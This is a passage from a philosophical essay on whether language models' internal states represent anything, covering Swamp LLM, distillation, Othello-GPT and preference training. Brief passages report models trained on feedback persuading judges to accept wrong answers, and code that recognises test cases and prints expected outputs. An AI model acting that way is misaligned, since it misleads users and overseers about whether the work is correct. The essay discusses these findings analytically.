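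Wu would probably reply that this produces only a "statistical encoding", a state that captures regularities in the data, rather than one the system uses because of what it is about. Wu also requires that a misrepresentation count as a failure within the system's own organisation, and not just for an observer. During training, the training program calculates the loss, and the finished network usually has nothing that measures its errors in the same way. But a frog that swallows a pellet may never register its mistake either, and it is still a mistake according to theories of selection. Wu's requirement may be reasonable for more sophisticated kinds of thought, but it goes beyond what historical accounts of content were meant to provide.

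### Functions that come from designers

Even if gradient descent can't give a language model functions, its engineers might. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because somebody designed it for that, and the first one had this function before anybody copied it. Shea accepts that functions can come from design, and Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that language models undergo selection at least to the extent that other artefacts do, because people make many choices in building them.

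Deriving a network's functions entirely from its designers' intentions has two drawbacks. The network's states would have meaning in much the way that a fuel gauge does, because people gave it to them. Designers also rarely have intentions about a network's inner states. Lucie asks what the number 13,483 means at the start of the output of a neuron in the middle of SmartCredit, and the bank replies that it means nothing by itself. The programmers wanted a network that produced good credit scores and had no plans for that neuron, so design might give a function to the final score but probably not to that neuron's output. Training, by contrast, adjusts the weights on which every neuron's output depends.

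Design and training can also conflict. Suppose the human assessors unfairly marked down people who followed fans of French film on Twitter, although these people repaid their loans as reliably as anyone else. SmartCredit would learn to mark them down too, because that would bring its scores closer to the assessors' scores. If Lucie's 550 is low for this reason, it is a mistake given that the bank wanted SmartCredit to measure creditworthiness, but correct by what training rewarded. A theory that accepts both sources of function has to say which one fixes the content of the score, or allow that the score has two contents.

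The words that a language model produces may get a function from yet another source, the language they belong to. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) doubts that such models are sources of mental content. But he draws on Millikan's theory of language to argue that the words they produce can still be meaningful, because words depend on a language that already exists. If he is right, a model's sentence containing the word "cats" could be about cats even if training gave no function to any of the model's activations. That would leave open whether the activations themselves are about anything.

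### When two signals always agree

If x2 in the earlier two-weight network also equalled y every time, as x1 does, the two gradients would always be equal, so both weights would rise together and stop at 0.5. Any other pair of weights that add up to 1 would have predicted y equally well. Nothing in this history would have favoured responding to x1 over x2, or the reverse.

This is a version of Jerry Fodor's frog problem simple enough to calculate. If the network later receives an input in which x1 is 1 and x2 is −1, it outputs 0. We can't tell from its history what it was supposed to detect, and so we can't tell what, if anything, it has failed to detect. Saying that its function is to respond to the two signals together, as Nicholas Agar does with the frog's "small, dark, moving frog food", doesn't settle what the network should do when the signals disagree.

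The finished weights can be misleading about what training selected for. Suppose that w1 had started at 0.4 and w2 at zero. Both weights would rise by 0.3, ending at 0.7 and 0.3. When the inputs disagree, this network's output has the same sign as x1, so it looks like an x1 detector. But the difference of 0.4 between the weights was there before training, so the network was not selected for relying more on x1, even though it does.

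Unlike a frog's evolution, a network's training can be recorded in full, down to every batch and update. Researchers can also train the network again from the same starting point, adding a few examples in which x2 is wrong. Training would then favor x1. But this shows what a different history would have selected for, and doesn't settle what the original one selected for. More detailed records of the original run wouldn't help either, because it contained no examples that could separate the two signals.

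The length of training also matters. In the original version, where x2 is right 90% of the time, suppose that training stops after the sixth step. The weights are then about 0.57 and 0.36, and the loss has fallen from 1 to about 0.07. Both inputs have helped to reduce it, so we can reasonably say that training has favoured reliance on both. A hundred steps later, we could say this only of x1. As with penguins' flippers, the answer depends on which stretch of the past we count.

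The same caution applies to the unplanned abilities of large language models. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that these models can write code and learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, although nobody explicitly trained them to do so. They take this as evidence that the models do more than repeat patterns. On a historical account, it matters how each ability arose. Training data includes computer code and texts that set up a pattern and then continue it, so both abilities could have lowered the loss during pre-training. If they did, training favoured them even though no engineer had them in mind. If an ability never affected the loss, it is a by-product and pre-training gave it no function, however useful it has since become.

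Before saying that training selected a state for responding to one thing rather than another, we need to find training examples where the two did not coincide, and check that following the wrong one raised the loss. For a language model, the most important examples are those in which people wrote something false.

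## Networks with the same weights and different pasts

If training gives functions to a network's states, the states of two networks with identical weights could represent different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this consequence. The first version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, from 2023, didn't discuss duplicates, but they added two cases in a 2025 revision. A journal version followed in February 2026.

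### Swamp LLM and Lucky Pre-Training

In the thought experiment called Swamp LLM, engineers pre-train and then post-train a language model. They also fill a second network of the same design with random weights, and by sheer coincidence every weight matches the trained model's. The second network has never processed any text, but it answers questions exactly as the trained model does.

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that Swamp LLM's states are not about anything. On their view, a state is about something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and selection or learning favoured it for doing so. Nothing in the world has influenced Swamp LLM's weights, and no process has selected them. Its states therefore have no functions, and without these, they argue, there is no principled way to say which of its outputs are successes. If it named Oslo as the capital of Iceland,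 we would call that wrong, but nothing about the network would make it a mistake. They compare its sentences to words that ants happen to trace in sand.

Their point about information is convincing for what the weights store. If Iceland had a different capital, people would have written different things and the trained model would have different weights, while Swamp LLM's would be the same. The point is less convincing for the activations. Once somebody types "it's pouring here", Swamp LLM's activations depend on the message, and through it on the weather, just as the trained model's do. After the first prompt, the case against Swamp LLM rests mostly on its lack of functions.

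The network in Lucky Pre-Training has only been pre-trained, but it happens to have the same weights that another model reached through pre-training and post-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that pre-training alone can give some states content, so they accept that this network has whatever content its pre-training supplied. But states that got their content from post-training in the other model have no content in this one.

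Suppose post-training rewarded the other model for rejecting the myth that swallowed chewing gum stays in the stomach for seven years. Both networks now reject the myth in the same words, but developers trained only one of them to answer such questions correctly. They trained the lucky one to predict what people write, so if most people who write about chewing gum repeat the myth, its true answer is a bad prediction.

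### The odds against a Swamp LLM

A model with 7 billion weights, at 16 bits each, consists of 1.12 × 10¹¹ bits. If a fair coin toss settled each bit, the chance of matching all of them would be

2^(−1.12 × 10¹¹) ≈ 10^(−3.4 × 10¹⁰)

or one in 1 followed by about 34 billion zeros.

Real starting weights aren't set by coin tosses, and a network can behave like another without having exactly the same weights. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the chance that random starting weights would give almost the same predictions as Pythia 31M, a small trained language model. They put it at about one in 1 followed by 360 million zeros, which they compare to correctly guessing a particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. Per weight, these odds are worse than the coin-toss odds, even though the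 weights don't have to match exactly. This is probably because starting weights cluster near zero and training can move them far from it. Their method can also underestimate the chance.

None of this affects the argument, because a theory of content has consequences for Swamp LLM and Swampman whether or not either ever exists.

The odds of matching a trained network by chance also depend on its size. The earlier two-weight network finishes training with weights of 1 and 0. At 16 bits each, two weights have about 4.3 billion (2³²) possible settings, and a computer drawing pairs at random could hit 1 and 0 within minutes. An engineer could also type them in by hand. We would then have three identical networks, one with a history of selection, one with a history of design and one with neither. Papineau can set Swampman aside as imaginary, but he couldn't set the random pair aside for that reason.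 He could say instead that a network with two weights is too simple to represent anything, whatever its past.

### Whether the difference explains anything

A finished network's predictions depend only on the prompt and the weights:

p(next token) = f(prompt, θ)

Two networks with the same weights give the same probabilities after every prompt, and the same change to an activation has the same effect in both. Someone who knew all the weights could work out everything either network would do without knowing its past. A critic can conclude that if the two differ in content, content explains nothing about what they do.

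The usual historical reply is that content explains why a system succeeds and why it is the way it is. The weights explain why both networks print "Reykjavik", but not why this is the right answer, since that also depends on Iceland. The trained model is right because the facts shaped what people wrote and training fitted the weights to that text, while Swamp LLM is right by luck.

The networks do differ in how their weights came to fit the facts, but the fit is enough to explain why each will answer correctly tomorrow. Similarly, a key that a locksmith cut and a splinter of metal that happens to have the same shape both open the door because of their shape.

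History is more useful when we don't know the weights in detail. Kazakhstan renamed its capital Nur-Sultan in 2019 and restored the name Astana in 2022. If a model's training text ends in 2021, we can predict that it won't be able to report the second change or much else that has happened since 2021. We couldn't predict this about a network if we knew only that its weights were random. We can predict it about Swamp LLM because, in the story, its weights match those of a trained model, much as we can predict that Swampman has a liver.

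Some researchers with no stake in the dispute about meaning support the claim that history explains why a network is the way it is. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that models are snapshots of a process and that a science of AI should ask why a behaviour emerged in training. Trott's *How a model got its weights* quotes one of their reasons, which is that an account of the process applies to any model it produces and not just to one set of weights.

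Trott describes an experiment on models that learned from the same data in the same order but started from different random weights. Their predictions converged, then diverged and then, mainly in the larger models, slowly converged again. He suggests that the early agreement comes from simple statistics, such as how common each word is. This is the reverse of Swamp LLM, because the weights differ and the shared history helps explain the resemblance. But the explanation doesn't rely on content, so it would be just as good if none of the activations were about anything.

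In a later post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a good theory of content for neural networks should separate content from mere correlation, explain error, identify the vehicles of content and help predict what happens when researchers intervene on them. The predictions about interventions are the same for the trained model and Swamp LLM, and so are the vehicles if researchers identify them by their effects. History does matter for explaining error and for separating content from correlation. The critic's objection therefore succeeds only if something in a network's present structure or use can supply a standard of error without appeal to its history.

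*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) locates any reference that a language model achieves in stable numerical structures that affect its processing, but traces that reference to human practice, which reaches the model through language. Swamp LLM has the structures without the link to human practice, so someone who holds this view has to decide whether that link is essential to reference or only explains how such structures normally arise.

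### Copied and fine-tuned weights

Networks usually share weights because somebody copied them. When a company runs a model on a thousand machines, software writes the same weights to each machine's memory. Each copy appears almost as suddenly as Swamp LLM, and nobody has trained it. But it has its weights because the original had them, and if the original's weights had been different, the copy's would have been too.

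In one respect, copies of a network fit biological definitions of function better than the original does, because a copy has an ancestor, as a newborn's heart does. Coelho Mollo and Millière think copied weights keep their content even inside a new system. Some models that accept images, such as Flamingo and LLaVA, connect an image-processing network to an existing language model whose weights stay frozen. They say the combined system inherits whatever content the language model had.

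A copy can inherit a history without being exact. Developers often round weights so that a model will run on cheaper hardware, and a weight of 0.298 might become 0.3. No training step produced 0.3, but the weight has that value because training produced 0.298, so the value has an inherited history. If a hardware fault changes the weight to 0.7 instead, training does not explain the new value.

Fine-tuning gives a network two histories. A method called LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021 and which developers now use widely, keeps them apart. It freezes a large table of pre-trained weights, W, and trains two narrow tables, B and A, whose product corrects it:

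W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. We can identify the numbers that came from fine-tuning, but we can't divide the activations in the same way, because each one depends on the sum.

Grindrod objects that fine-tuning isn't what makes language models impressive, so it would be odd if such a marginal procedure determined whether they mean anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output and content are separate matters. Many simple animals have states with content, and a complicated system might produce impressive output without any. This answers Grindrod, but it is harder to accept that so little training might be enough. They say that even brief fine-tuning would begin to give functions to Swamp LLM's states.

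Suppose somebody trains the random pair, with its weights of 1 and 0, on a thousand new examples. Its output is already right every time, so the gradient is zero and the weights don't change. If keeping a weight because it works is enough to give it a function, the pair acquires a function anyway. Someone who thinks meaning requires a history can compare this to a new mutation, which has no function at first but has one in later generations that carry it unchanged. In this case, though, a single network begins to represent something without changing.

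A well-chosen prompt might even be enough. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that when a prompt contains worked examples, a model may perform a kind of optimisation in its activations, without changing any weights. Swamp LLM would do the same. If this counts as selection, some of its states could acquire content during its first conversation. Coelho Mollo and Millière could avoid this conclusion by saying, as Millikan does of Swampman, that nothing counts as learning unless the mechanism behind it already has a function.

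### A network that never saw a 3

In *distillation*, one network learns to reproduce the outputs of another. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularised the method in 2015. In one experiment, they trained a large network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained a smaller one to match its probabilities. They left every 3 out of the small network's examples, but it could still learn something about 3s because the large network gave some 2s and 8s a tiny probability of being a 3. At first the small network answered "3" far too rarely. After the researchers adjusted a single number to correct this, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

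The small network's training data contained no 3s, but its outputs are causally linked to 3s through the large network, which had learned from real ones. In this way the small network resembles a person who has heard about uranium but never come across any. If past contact can be indirect, the small network's answer "3" can be about 3s.

A theory based on selection gives a more awkward result, because training rewarded the small network for agreeing with the large one. If the large network classifies a badly written 3 as an 8 and the small network outputs "3", the small network has given the right answer but failed to do what its training selected for. We can count its answer as correct only if we take the standard from the large network's training or from what the researchers wanted.

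Distillation has since become a common way to train language models. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released small models trained on text from its large reasoning model, R1. Later that year, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can pass from one model to another through text that seems unrelated to it. They instructed a model to love owls and had it produce lists of numbers, then fine-tuned a second model on the lists. The second model then named owls as its favourite animal much more often, but mainly when both models had started from the same base model.

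The fine-tuning rewarded the second model only for predicting numbers, so on a selected-effects account its preference for owls is a by-product, and the fine-tuning gave it no function. A theory based on past causes could treat the preference as inherited, because there is a clear causal path to it from the first model's preference.

### Weights that nobody trained

In January 2023, researchers at DeepMind released Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. One such program counts how often each token occurs in a sequence. The compiler works out the weights from the program, without training data or gradient descent, so they come from design rather than learning.

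SmartCredit's programmers had no plans for what its inner neurons would represent, but in a compiled network each variable in the program has its own place in the activations. Because the program determines that a certain activation stands for a count, that activation's meaning comes from an interpreter, as a fuel gauge's does.

Later work has combined design with training. InterpBench, a 2024 test set for interpretability methods, contains networks trained so that their inner workings match a known program, partly because compiled weights look unlike trained ones. If the training succeeds, an inner state has the same function whether we go by the network's design or by what training selected it to do.

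Other researchers have found useful networks inside random ones. In a 2019 paper, Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues left a network's weights at their random starting values and gave each connection a score. Gradient descent adjusted the scores, and the network used only its highest-scoring connections. The resulting subnetwork classified photographs as well as a larger, standard trained network. In 2020, theorists proved that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that closely approximates any given smaller network.

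Each weight in such a subnetwork got its value by chance, but selection determined which weights are used. The pattern of connections has a history of selection, so the activations that depend on that pattern could have functions even though no weight has ever changed.

In 2024, another group trained only the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back, leaving the rest of a transformer random. The network still learned to add decimal numbers and check whether brackets balanced. Selection shaped how it used its middle layers, but not the layers themselves. Inspecting a network may not reveal whether its layers were trained, since *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar interpretability scores for random and trained networks.

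The real procedure closest to Swamp LLM is what Scherlis and Belrose call "Guess & Check". It draws complete sets of random weights until one fits the training examples well enough. They cite a 2022 study in which such methods produced networks that handled new examples about as well as networks trained by gradient descent, at least on very simple tasks. The procedure never adjusts a weight, but it selects the network because it fits the examples.

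Suppose an engineer draws Swamp LLM's weights in this way, tests the network and keeps it because its answers are good. On a theory that requires only retention, the network would have a function, at least as a whole, but it would have none if she had kept it without testing it. A theorist who finds this absurd can deny that filtering ever confers functions. But the search for subnetworks also selects from random weights, so the theorist needs a reason to treat it differently. The best reason is probably that the search changes its scores step by step, so later choices build on earlier ones, whereas Guess & Check starts afresh with every draw.

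## Whether a next-word predictor represents text or the world

If training gives functions to a network's states, those functions depend on what the training rewards. Pre-training rewards only good guesses about the next token. A state that helps a network continue a sentence about whales may therefore have the function of tracking only how people write about whales, not whales themselves. Most of what people write about whales is true, so the difference is usually hard to see, but it matters where they are wrong.

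### A myth that most people repeat

Suppose the training text contains many sentences that begin "Swallowed chewing gum stays in the body for several". In 70% of them the next word is "years", which is a myth, and in 30% it is "days", which is true. Suppose also that nothing earlier in the text gives a clue to which word is coming. If a network gives "years" a probability of p and "days" the rest, its average loss on that word is

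L(p) = −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest when 0.7/p = 0.3/(1 − p), so p = 0.7 and the loss is about 0.61. A network that gave the true answer a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of 1.64, and gradient descent would move it towards the myth.

So the best possible predictor gives a falsehood about chewing gum a probability of 0.7. The state behind this prediction is accurate if its function is to track what people write, but it misrepresents if its function is to track what happens to chewing gum. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) takes the view that pre-training gives the state the function of tracking what people write, because a training procedure that doesn't register falsehood can't select against it.

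In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested language models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models, which predict text best, were generally the least truthful. The researchers had chosen many of the questions because GPT-3 tended to get them wrong, so the scores exaggerate how often such models repeat myths. But the trend with size is what we would expect from the calculation.

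Real text usually offers more clues. Suppose a quarter of the chewing gum sentences come from medical pages, where "days" follows 90% of the time, and the rest come from chat forums, where it follows 10% of the time. "Days" still makes up 30% of the total. A network that can tell the two sources apart will cut its average loss from 0.61 to about 0.33, so training favours a state that distinguishes them. The network will then get the answer right on medical pages, but on the forums it will give the myth a probability of 0.9. Both predictions have the same average loss, and neither requires a state that tracks what happens to gum.

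### Proximate and ultimate functions

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the *proximate function* of a language model is to predict the next token, and that success at this depends only on language. But things often do one job by doing another, as the heart circulates oxygen by pumping blood. They call the broader goals that a model achieves by predicting tokens its *ultimate functions*. An ultimate function could be *world-involving*, meaning that success depends on how things are outside the text, as it would if the goal were to describe a real situation accurately.

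Papineau's idea of a specific function is a problem for the claim that a next-word predictor represents the world. On his view, the heart has done its part once it has pumped, even if the lungs then fail. A network that gives a probability of 0.7 to a myth found in its training text has also done its part, and the fault lies with the people who wrote the text. By this reasoning, pre-training gives the network's states the specific function of predicting text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore need to show that training sometimes selects states for tracking the world, and they offer one argument about pre-training and another about post-training.

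### The argument from pre-training

They regard this argument as the more controversial of the two. It goes roughly as follows:

1. People can describe any situation in a great many ways, so there are far more possible texts than situations for them to describe.
2. A network can lower its loss either by memorising particular sequences or by tracking the hidden factors that produced them.
3. Tracking the hidden factors takes fewer weights, and the saving grows with the number of texts for each situation.
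4. Training therefore favours states that track those factors.
5. A state that training favours because it tracks something has the function of tracking it.

To support the claim about efficiency, they cite a 2024 result by Grégoire Delétang and colleagues, who showed that minimising the next-token loss is equivalent to compressing the text as much as possible. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gave probability p, so a token with probability 0.5 takes one bit and one with probability 0.9 takes about 0.15. Better predictions therefore produce a smaller file. If the text consists of thousands of descriptions of routes through one city, working out the city's layout should save a lot of space.

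The argument is weakest on what counts as a hidden factor. What people believe about chewing gum shapes what they write about it at least as much as the gum does. The smallest possible file of the gum sentences would record that forum users mostly believe the myth, but recording that they are wrong would not make the file any smaller. These beliefs are also facts about the world outside the text, so a state that tracks them could have a world-involving function. But that state would be about the writers, and would be accurate even when they are mistaken about gum.

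Grindrod doubts that pre-training is enough for a different reason. He imagines a sophisticated artificial language whose words refer to nothing, and says a network could learn to predict it just as well. This is true, but such a language would need regularities for the network to learn, and something would have to produce them. If a program generated the text by tracking some hidden quantity, the argument would predict that the network comes to track that quantity too.

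### Othello-GPT

Kenneth Li and colleagues ran almost exactly this experiment in 2023, using the board game Othello. A player must place each disc so that it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves depend on the whole board, and one disc may change colour many times in a game.

The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of Othello, which a program had generated by choosing legal moves at random. Each game was a list of squares in the order of play, and the network received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To check whether it had memorised the games, they trained another network on data that left out every game beginning with one particular move of the four possible openings, then tested it on the games they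 had left out. Its top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time. A network could not have memorised every possible game in any case, since common estimates put the number at about 10⁵⁸.

They then trained a small second network, called a probe, to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty from the first network's activations. The probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% when they applied the same method to an untrained network.

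To test whether the network used this information, the researchers next altered its activations until the probe read a board with one square changed. The network's predictions then fit the altered board. On average, its list of legal moves differed from the correct list for that board by 0.12 squares, against 2.68 when the activations were not altered. The method worked just as well for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce.

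Later in 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found a simpler description of the same states. The network codes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player whose turn it is, and each of these corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. By moving the activations along such a direction, they could change a square from "yours" to "mine", and the predicted moves changed accordingly. In 2025 Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard reported that seven language models trained on Othello moves also learned to encode the board, with up to 99% accuracy.

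The probe shows that the activations carry information about the board, and altering them shows that the network uses this information. Training plausibly gave the activations the function of tracking the board, since a network that tracks it predicts fewer illegal moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the accuracy of these states depends on the actual state of the game, not just on patterns in the transcripts.

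Othello is an unusually easy case, though, because the list of moves completely determines the board. No transcript in the training data could misreport the position, so nothing in the network's history could favour tracking the board over tracking what the transcript implied about it. This is the earlier problem of two signals that always agree. The games were also played without a physical board, by a program that chose the squares.

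Suppose instead that a careless clerk records real games and sometimes writes down the wrong square. The players can see the board, so their later moves fit the real position and may look illegal given the written record. A network would predict those moves better if it worked out where the disc really went than if it relied on the transcript. Training would therefore favour working out the real position, and the network could represent the board correctly even where the transcript was wrong.

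So pre-training can favour tracking the facts over tracking what people say about them, as long as the facts go on to affect what people write. If a recipe on a cooking forum gives the wrong oven temperature, people will complain about burnt cakes. But swallowed chewing gum leaves the body without prompting anyone to correct the myth that it stays there for years. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim about pre-training to certain domains, which I expect include recipes but not chewing gum.

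### Whether networks recover the process behind their data

A network can predict well without having found the process that generated its data. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks nearly always proposed a legal next turn, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by their answers, it contained streets that don't exist. Closing 1% of the streets, which forced detours, cut the share of valid routes from almost 100% to 67%. Networks trained on random routes produced a more coherent map, perhaps because random routes contain more situations in which a wrong map leads to a wrong prediction.

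Vafa and other colleagues applied a stricter test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on orbits in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further on a few examples to output the force acting on a planet. This should have been easy if it had already learned Newton's mechanics, but it got the forces badly wrong. When the researchers looked for a formula that matched its answers, they found laws that made no physical sense and that varied with the sample of solar systems.

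The network could predict orbits without representing force, just as Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. A network that sees a long stretch of an orbit can continue it by fitting a curve, so its training may not have favoured a state that tracks force.

The same paper reports a similar result for Othello. After further training to output the whole board, networks often got some squares wrong but produced a board with the same legal next moves as the real one. They seemed to group boards by which moves they allowed. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, because a probe tests whether information about the board is present, while Vafa's method tests which differences a network relies on when it learns something new. But it suggests that a state's function may be narrower than the information it carries. Even if a probe can recover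 the complete board from a state, that state's function may be to track only the features that affect the next move.

In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Ziming Liu and colleagues followed up the orbit experiment. When they replaced tokens with continuous coordinates and added noise to the positions the network saw, a transformer learned to fit ellipses. When they also restricted it to the immediate past, it developed states that corresponded to Newtonian force. Without a long stretch of orbit to extend, the network had to work out the next position from the current situation, and the next position depends on the force. On a historical account, this is good evidence that the force states have a function, because changing what was useful for prediction changed which states the network developed.

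General text is less orderly than orbits or board games. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite evidence that language models also track the people and objects in a passage and use this information when they continue it. These findings show that a model keeps track of what a text describes. It would need to do this for a novel as well as for a laboratory report, even though there is no real beaker for the novel to be wrong about when it says that a beaker is empty.

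### The argument from post-training

Post-training can reward answers for being true. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's example, judges compare pairs of answers and consider only which is more accurate. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The training program changes the weights so that answers like the ones the judges preferred become more probable.
2. Some activations make accurate answers more probable because they carry information about the facts, and the training strengthens their influence.
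3. These activations therefore have their role because they fit the facts, so fitting the facts is their function.
4. The sentences they help to produce get their meaning from them.

One method of training on such pairs is direct preference optimisation, which compares the model's new probabilities with its old ones. In the chewing gum case, the old probabilities are 0.3 for "days" and 0.7 for "years". If the new ones are d and y, and the judges prefer "days", a simple version of the loss is

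L = −log σ(log(d/0.3) − log(y/0.7))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). (The full version includes a constant that limits how far the model moves from its original behaviour.) Before any change the loss is 0.69. If d rises to 0.8 and y falls to 0.2, it drops to 0.10. The same change would have raised the pre-training loss from 0.61 to 1.19. What was a good prediction of the text is now an error that training corrects.

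This argument works even if the model is inaccurate, because a state that training selected for tracking the facts can fail to track them, just as a frog's signal can misfire. Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the argument from accuracy only to subjects on which the training emphasised accuracy, but they think that training for helpfulness and harmlessness may also give states world-involving functions. Instructions for fixing a dripping tap, for example, are helpful only if the tap stops dripping.

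This restriction may be stronger than they need. Judges can check only a tiny fraction of the answers a model will give. If training strengthens a general mechanism for selecting well-supported answers, the states it produces for new questions could have derived functions in Millikan's sense, as a new pattern on an octopus's skin does. If training only corrects particular answers, the model's states might be about chewing gum while its states concerning the rivers of Mongolia track only text. Which of these happens is an empirical question that the argument doesn't settle.

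Grindrod thinks fine-tuning is too marginal to create aboutness, but even a small amount of it can introduce a standard of success that depends on the world. His premise is also weaker now because, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, models' capabilities depend much more on fine-tuning than they did in 2023.

Biology also gives examples of small changes that create new functions. Feathers probably kept some dinosaurs warm before any of them could fly. When selection began to favour feathers for flight, most of their structure was already there. Similarly, pre-training could build a state that carries information about chewing gum because this helps predict medical pages, and post-training could give that state the function of getting the facts right.

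### Whether raters reward truth

In practice, post-training rarely checks answers directly against the facts. A person judges each answer by what she already believes, perhaps after looking something up. Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, bases much of his case against Coelho Mollo and Millière on this. (The journal issue is dated 2023, but the paper responds to their 2025 revision.) He argues that raters apply standards about the world to the text but the model receives only a score, so its connection to the world is derived from theirs.

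A rater who believes that swallowed gum stays in the body for years will reward a model for saying so. When raters are right, the answers they approve of are also true, so only the cases where they are wrong can show whether training selected for approval or truth. In those cases, raters reward the answer they believe instead of the true one. This is an important difference from the frog, which gets no food from a pellet however much the pellet looks like a fly.

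In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge models' answers to reading questions and programming tasks. Training on human feedback made the models no better at the tasks, but it made people more likely to accept wrong answers, by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming tasks. On a selected-effects account, at least some of the states behind those answers had the function of persuading the judges.

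Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that animals also learn from signals that can be wrong. A rat learns to press a lever that delivers sugar because sugar tastes sweet, but saccharin also tastes sweet and doesn't feed it. The rat's sense of taste still has the function of detecting food. Similarly, raters' beliefs have the function of fitting the facts, and developers may check raters' judgements against reliable sources and drop those who do badly. Truth then indirectly explains why the model's states were useful. But this reply holds only to the extent that the checks track the truth. If developers select raters for agreeing with one another, the checks won't catch a myth that all the raters share.

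Cojocariu's deeper objection would apply even if every rater were right. He argues that teleosemantics earned its credibility with animals such as frogs, whose states are selected by the same world that they represent. A frog that misses flies goes hungry. A language model's states are selected by text rather than by the world, raters supply the standard, and the model is rewarded for producing suitable language. He concludes that the theory doesn't apply to language models.

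The point about hunger, like the objection that a network has nothing to lose, adds a condition that selected-effects theories don't have. But Cojocariu is also concerned with how states are connected to the world now. If the fly disappears, the frog's detector stops firing, whereas putting out a fire has no effect on a language model's states concerning fire. This difference is real, but many human thoughts lack such a connection too. A historian's beliefs are about Julius Caesar even though nothing that happens today can switch them on or off as the fly does the frog's detector. Cojocariu can answer that the historian has encountered people, knives and blood, while a language model has encountered only text. He is then requiring a system to have some direct contact with the world before any of its states can be about anything, which is closer to Davidson's view than to a theory of selection.

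Cojocariu illustrates the model's lack of contact with the world by imagining settlers who take a language model to Mars. The settlers' use of words such as "outside" and "heavy" changes with their surroundings, but the model still suggests stepping outside for some fresh air. He compares the model to a map of Earth carried to Mars. The comparison doesn't quite support his conclusion, because a map of Earth is still about Earth when it is on Mars. The advice is dangerous because it would be true on Earth and is false on Mars. If the model's states had no content, they couldn't be out of date. Cojocariu could say that only the settlers' interpretation makes the advice false, but then the example would assume, rather than show, that the model's states lack content.

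### Training on real outcomes

Raters and their beliefs can drop out if the reward depends directly on what happens. The kinds of training differ in what would happen if most people were wrong about a relevant fact:

| Training | What counts as success | If most people are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Predicting the token the writer used | The error usually lowers the loss |
| Human preferences | Producing the answer a rater prefers | Raters who share the error reward it |
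| Automatic tests | Passing the test | The result depends on whether the test is right |
| A robot's own attempts | Reaching the goal | Their opinion makes no difference |

Adding a camera or a body to a model isn't enough to make its internal states about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss CLIP, a 2021 network trained to match pictures with captions. Its activations carry information about the things in the pictures, but its training rewarded only correct matches. In SayCan, a 2022 system, a language model breaks an instruction into simple steps for a robot. Since nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, they conclude that the robot adds nothing to what the model's states are about.

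They think newer robot models are different. Networks such as RT-2, OpenVLA and Google's Gemini Robotics turn images and instructions into movements, so training can favour states that help them act successfully. If a state that tracks a cup's position guides the gripper, the gripper closes on the cup when the state is accurate and misses when it isn't.

However, RT-2 and OpenVLA learned largely by imitation. OpenVLA's developers trained it on about 970,000 recorded demonstrations, and the network lowered its loss by predicting the recorded movements, even when a demonstrator had mistakenly reached too far to the left. The recordings reflect facts about the world mainly because the demonstrations usually succeed, much as pre-training text reflects them because people usually write the truth. Demonstrations are better evidence than sentences in one respect, since a person who is wrong about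 where the cup is will normally fail to pick it up, but the network's immediate task is still to copy the demonstrator's movements.

Training on a robot's own attempts goes further. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described π*0.6, a model that learns from demonstrations, human corrections, and its own successes and failures at tasks such as folding laundry and making espresso. If it misjudges where a shirt's edge is, the shirt doesn't fold, whatever anyone believes about the shirt. A person may still label the attempt a success or failure, but seeing whether a shirt is folded is much easier than knowing how long gum stays in the body. A state selected this way has about as good a claim to a world-involving function as the pigeon's state that indicates a red light.

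Language models that use tools can also learn from outcomes. When a model writes a program and the training rewards it only if the program passes a set of tests, success depends on what a computer does when it runs the code. Here too, how far a function involves the world depends on the check that selected it, and the tests check only a sample of what the program is supposed to do. A model that learns to write code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers has succeeded by the standard of the training, even though the program is useless.

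Even where the reward depends on the world, it may be unclear which state has the function or what that state represents. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in a tool-using system belongs to the language model, to a planning component or to the whole loop of actions and results. They also suggest that the contents may not match human concepts. For example, a robot's training may have favoured a state that tracks cups, or one that tracks anything with a rim its gripper can close on. The robot's history can't settle which until it meets a cup without a graspable rim.

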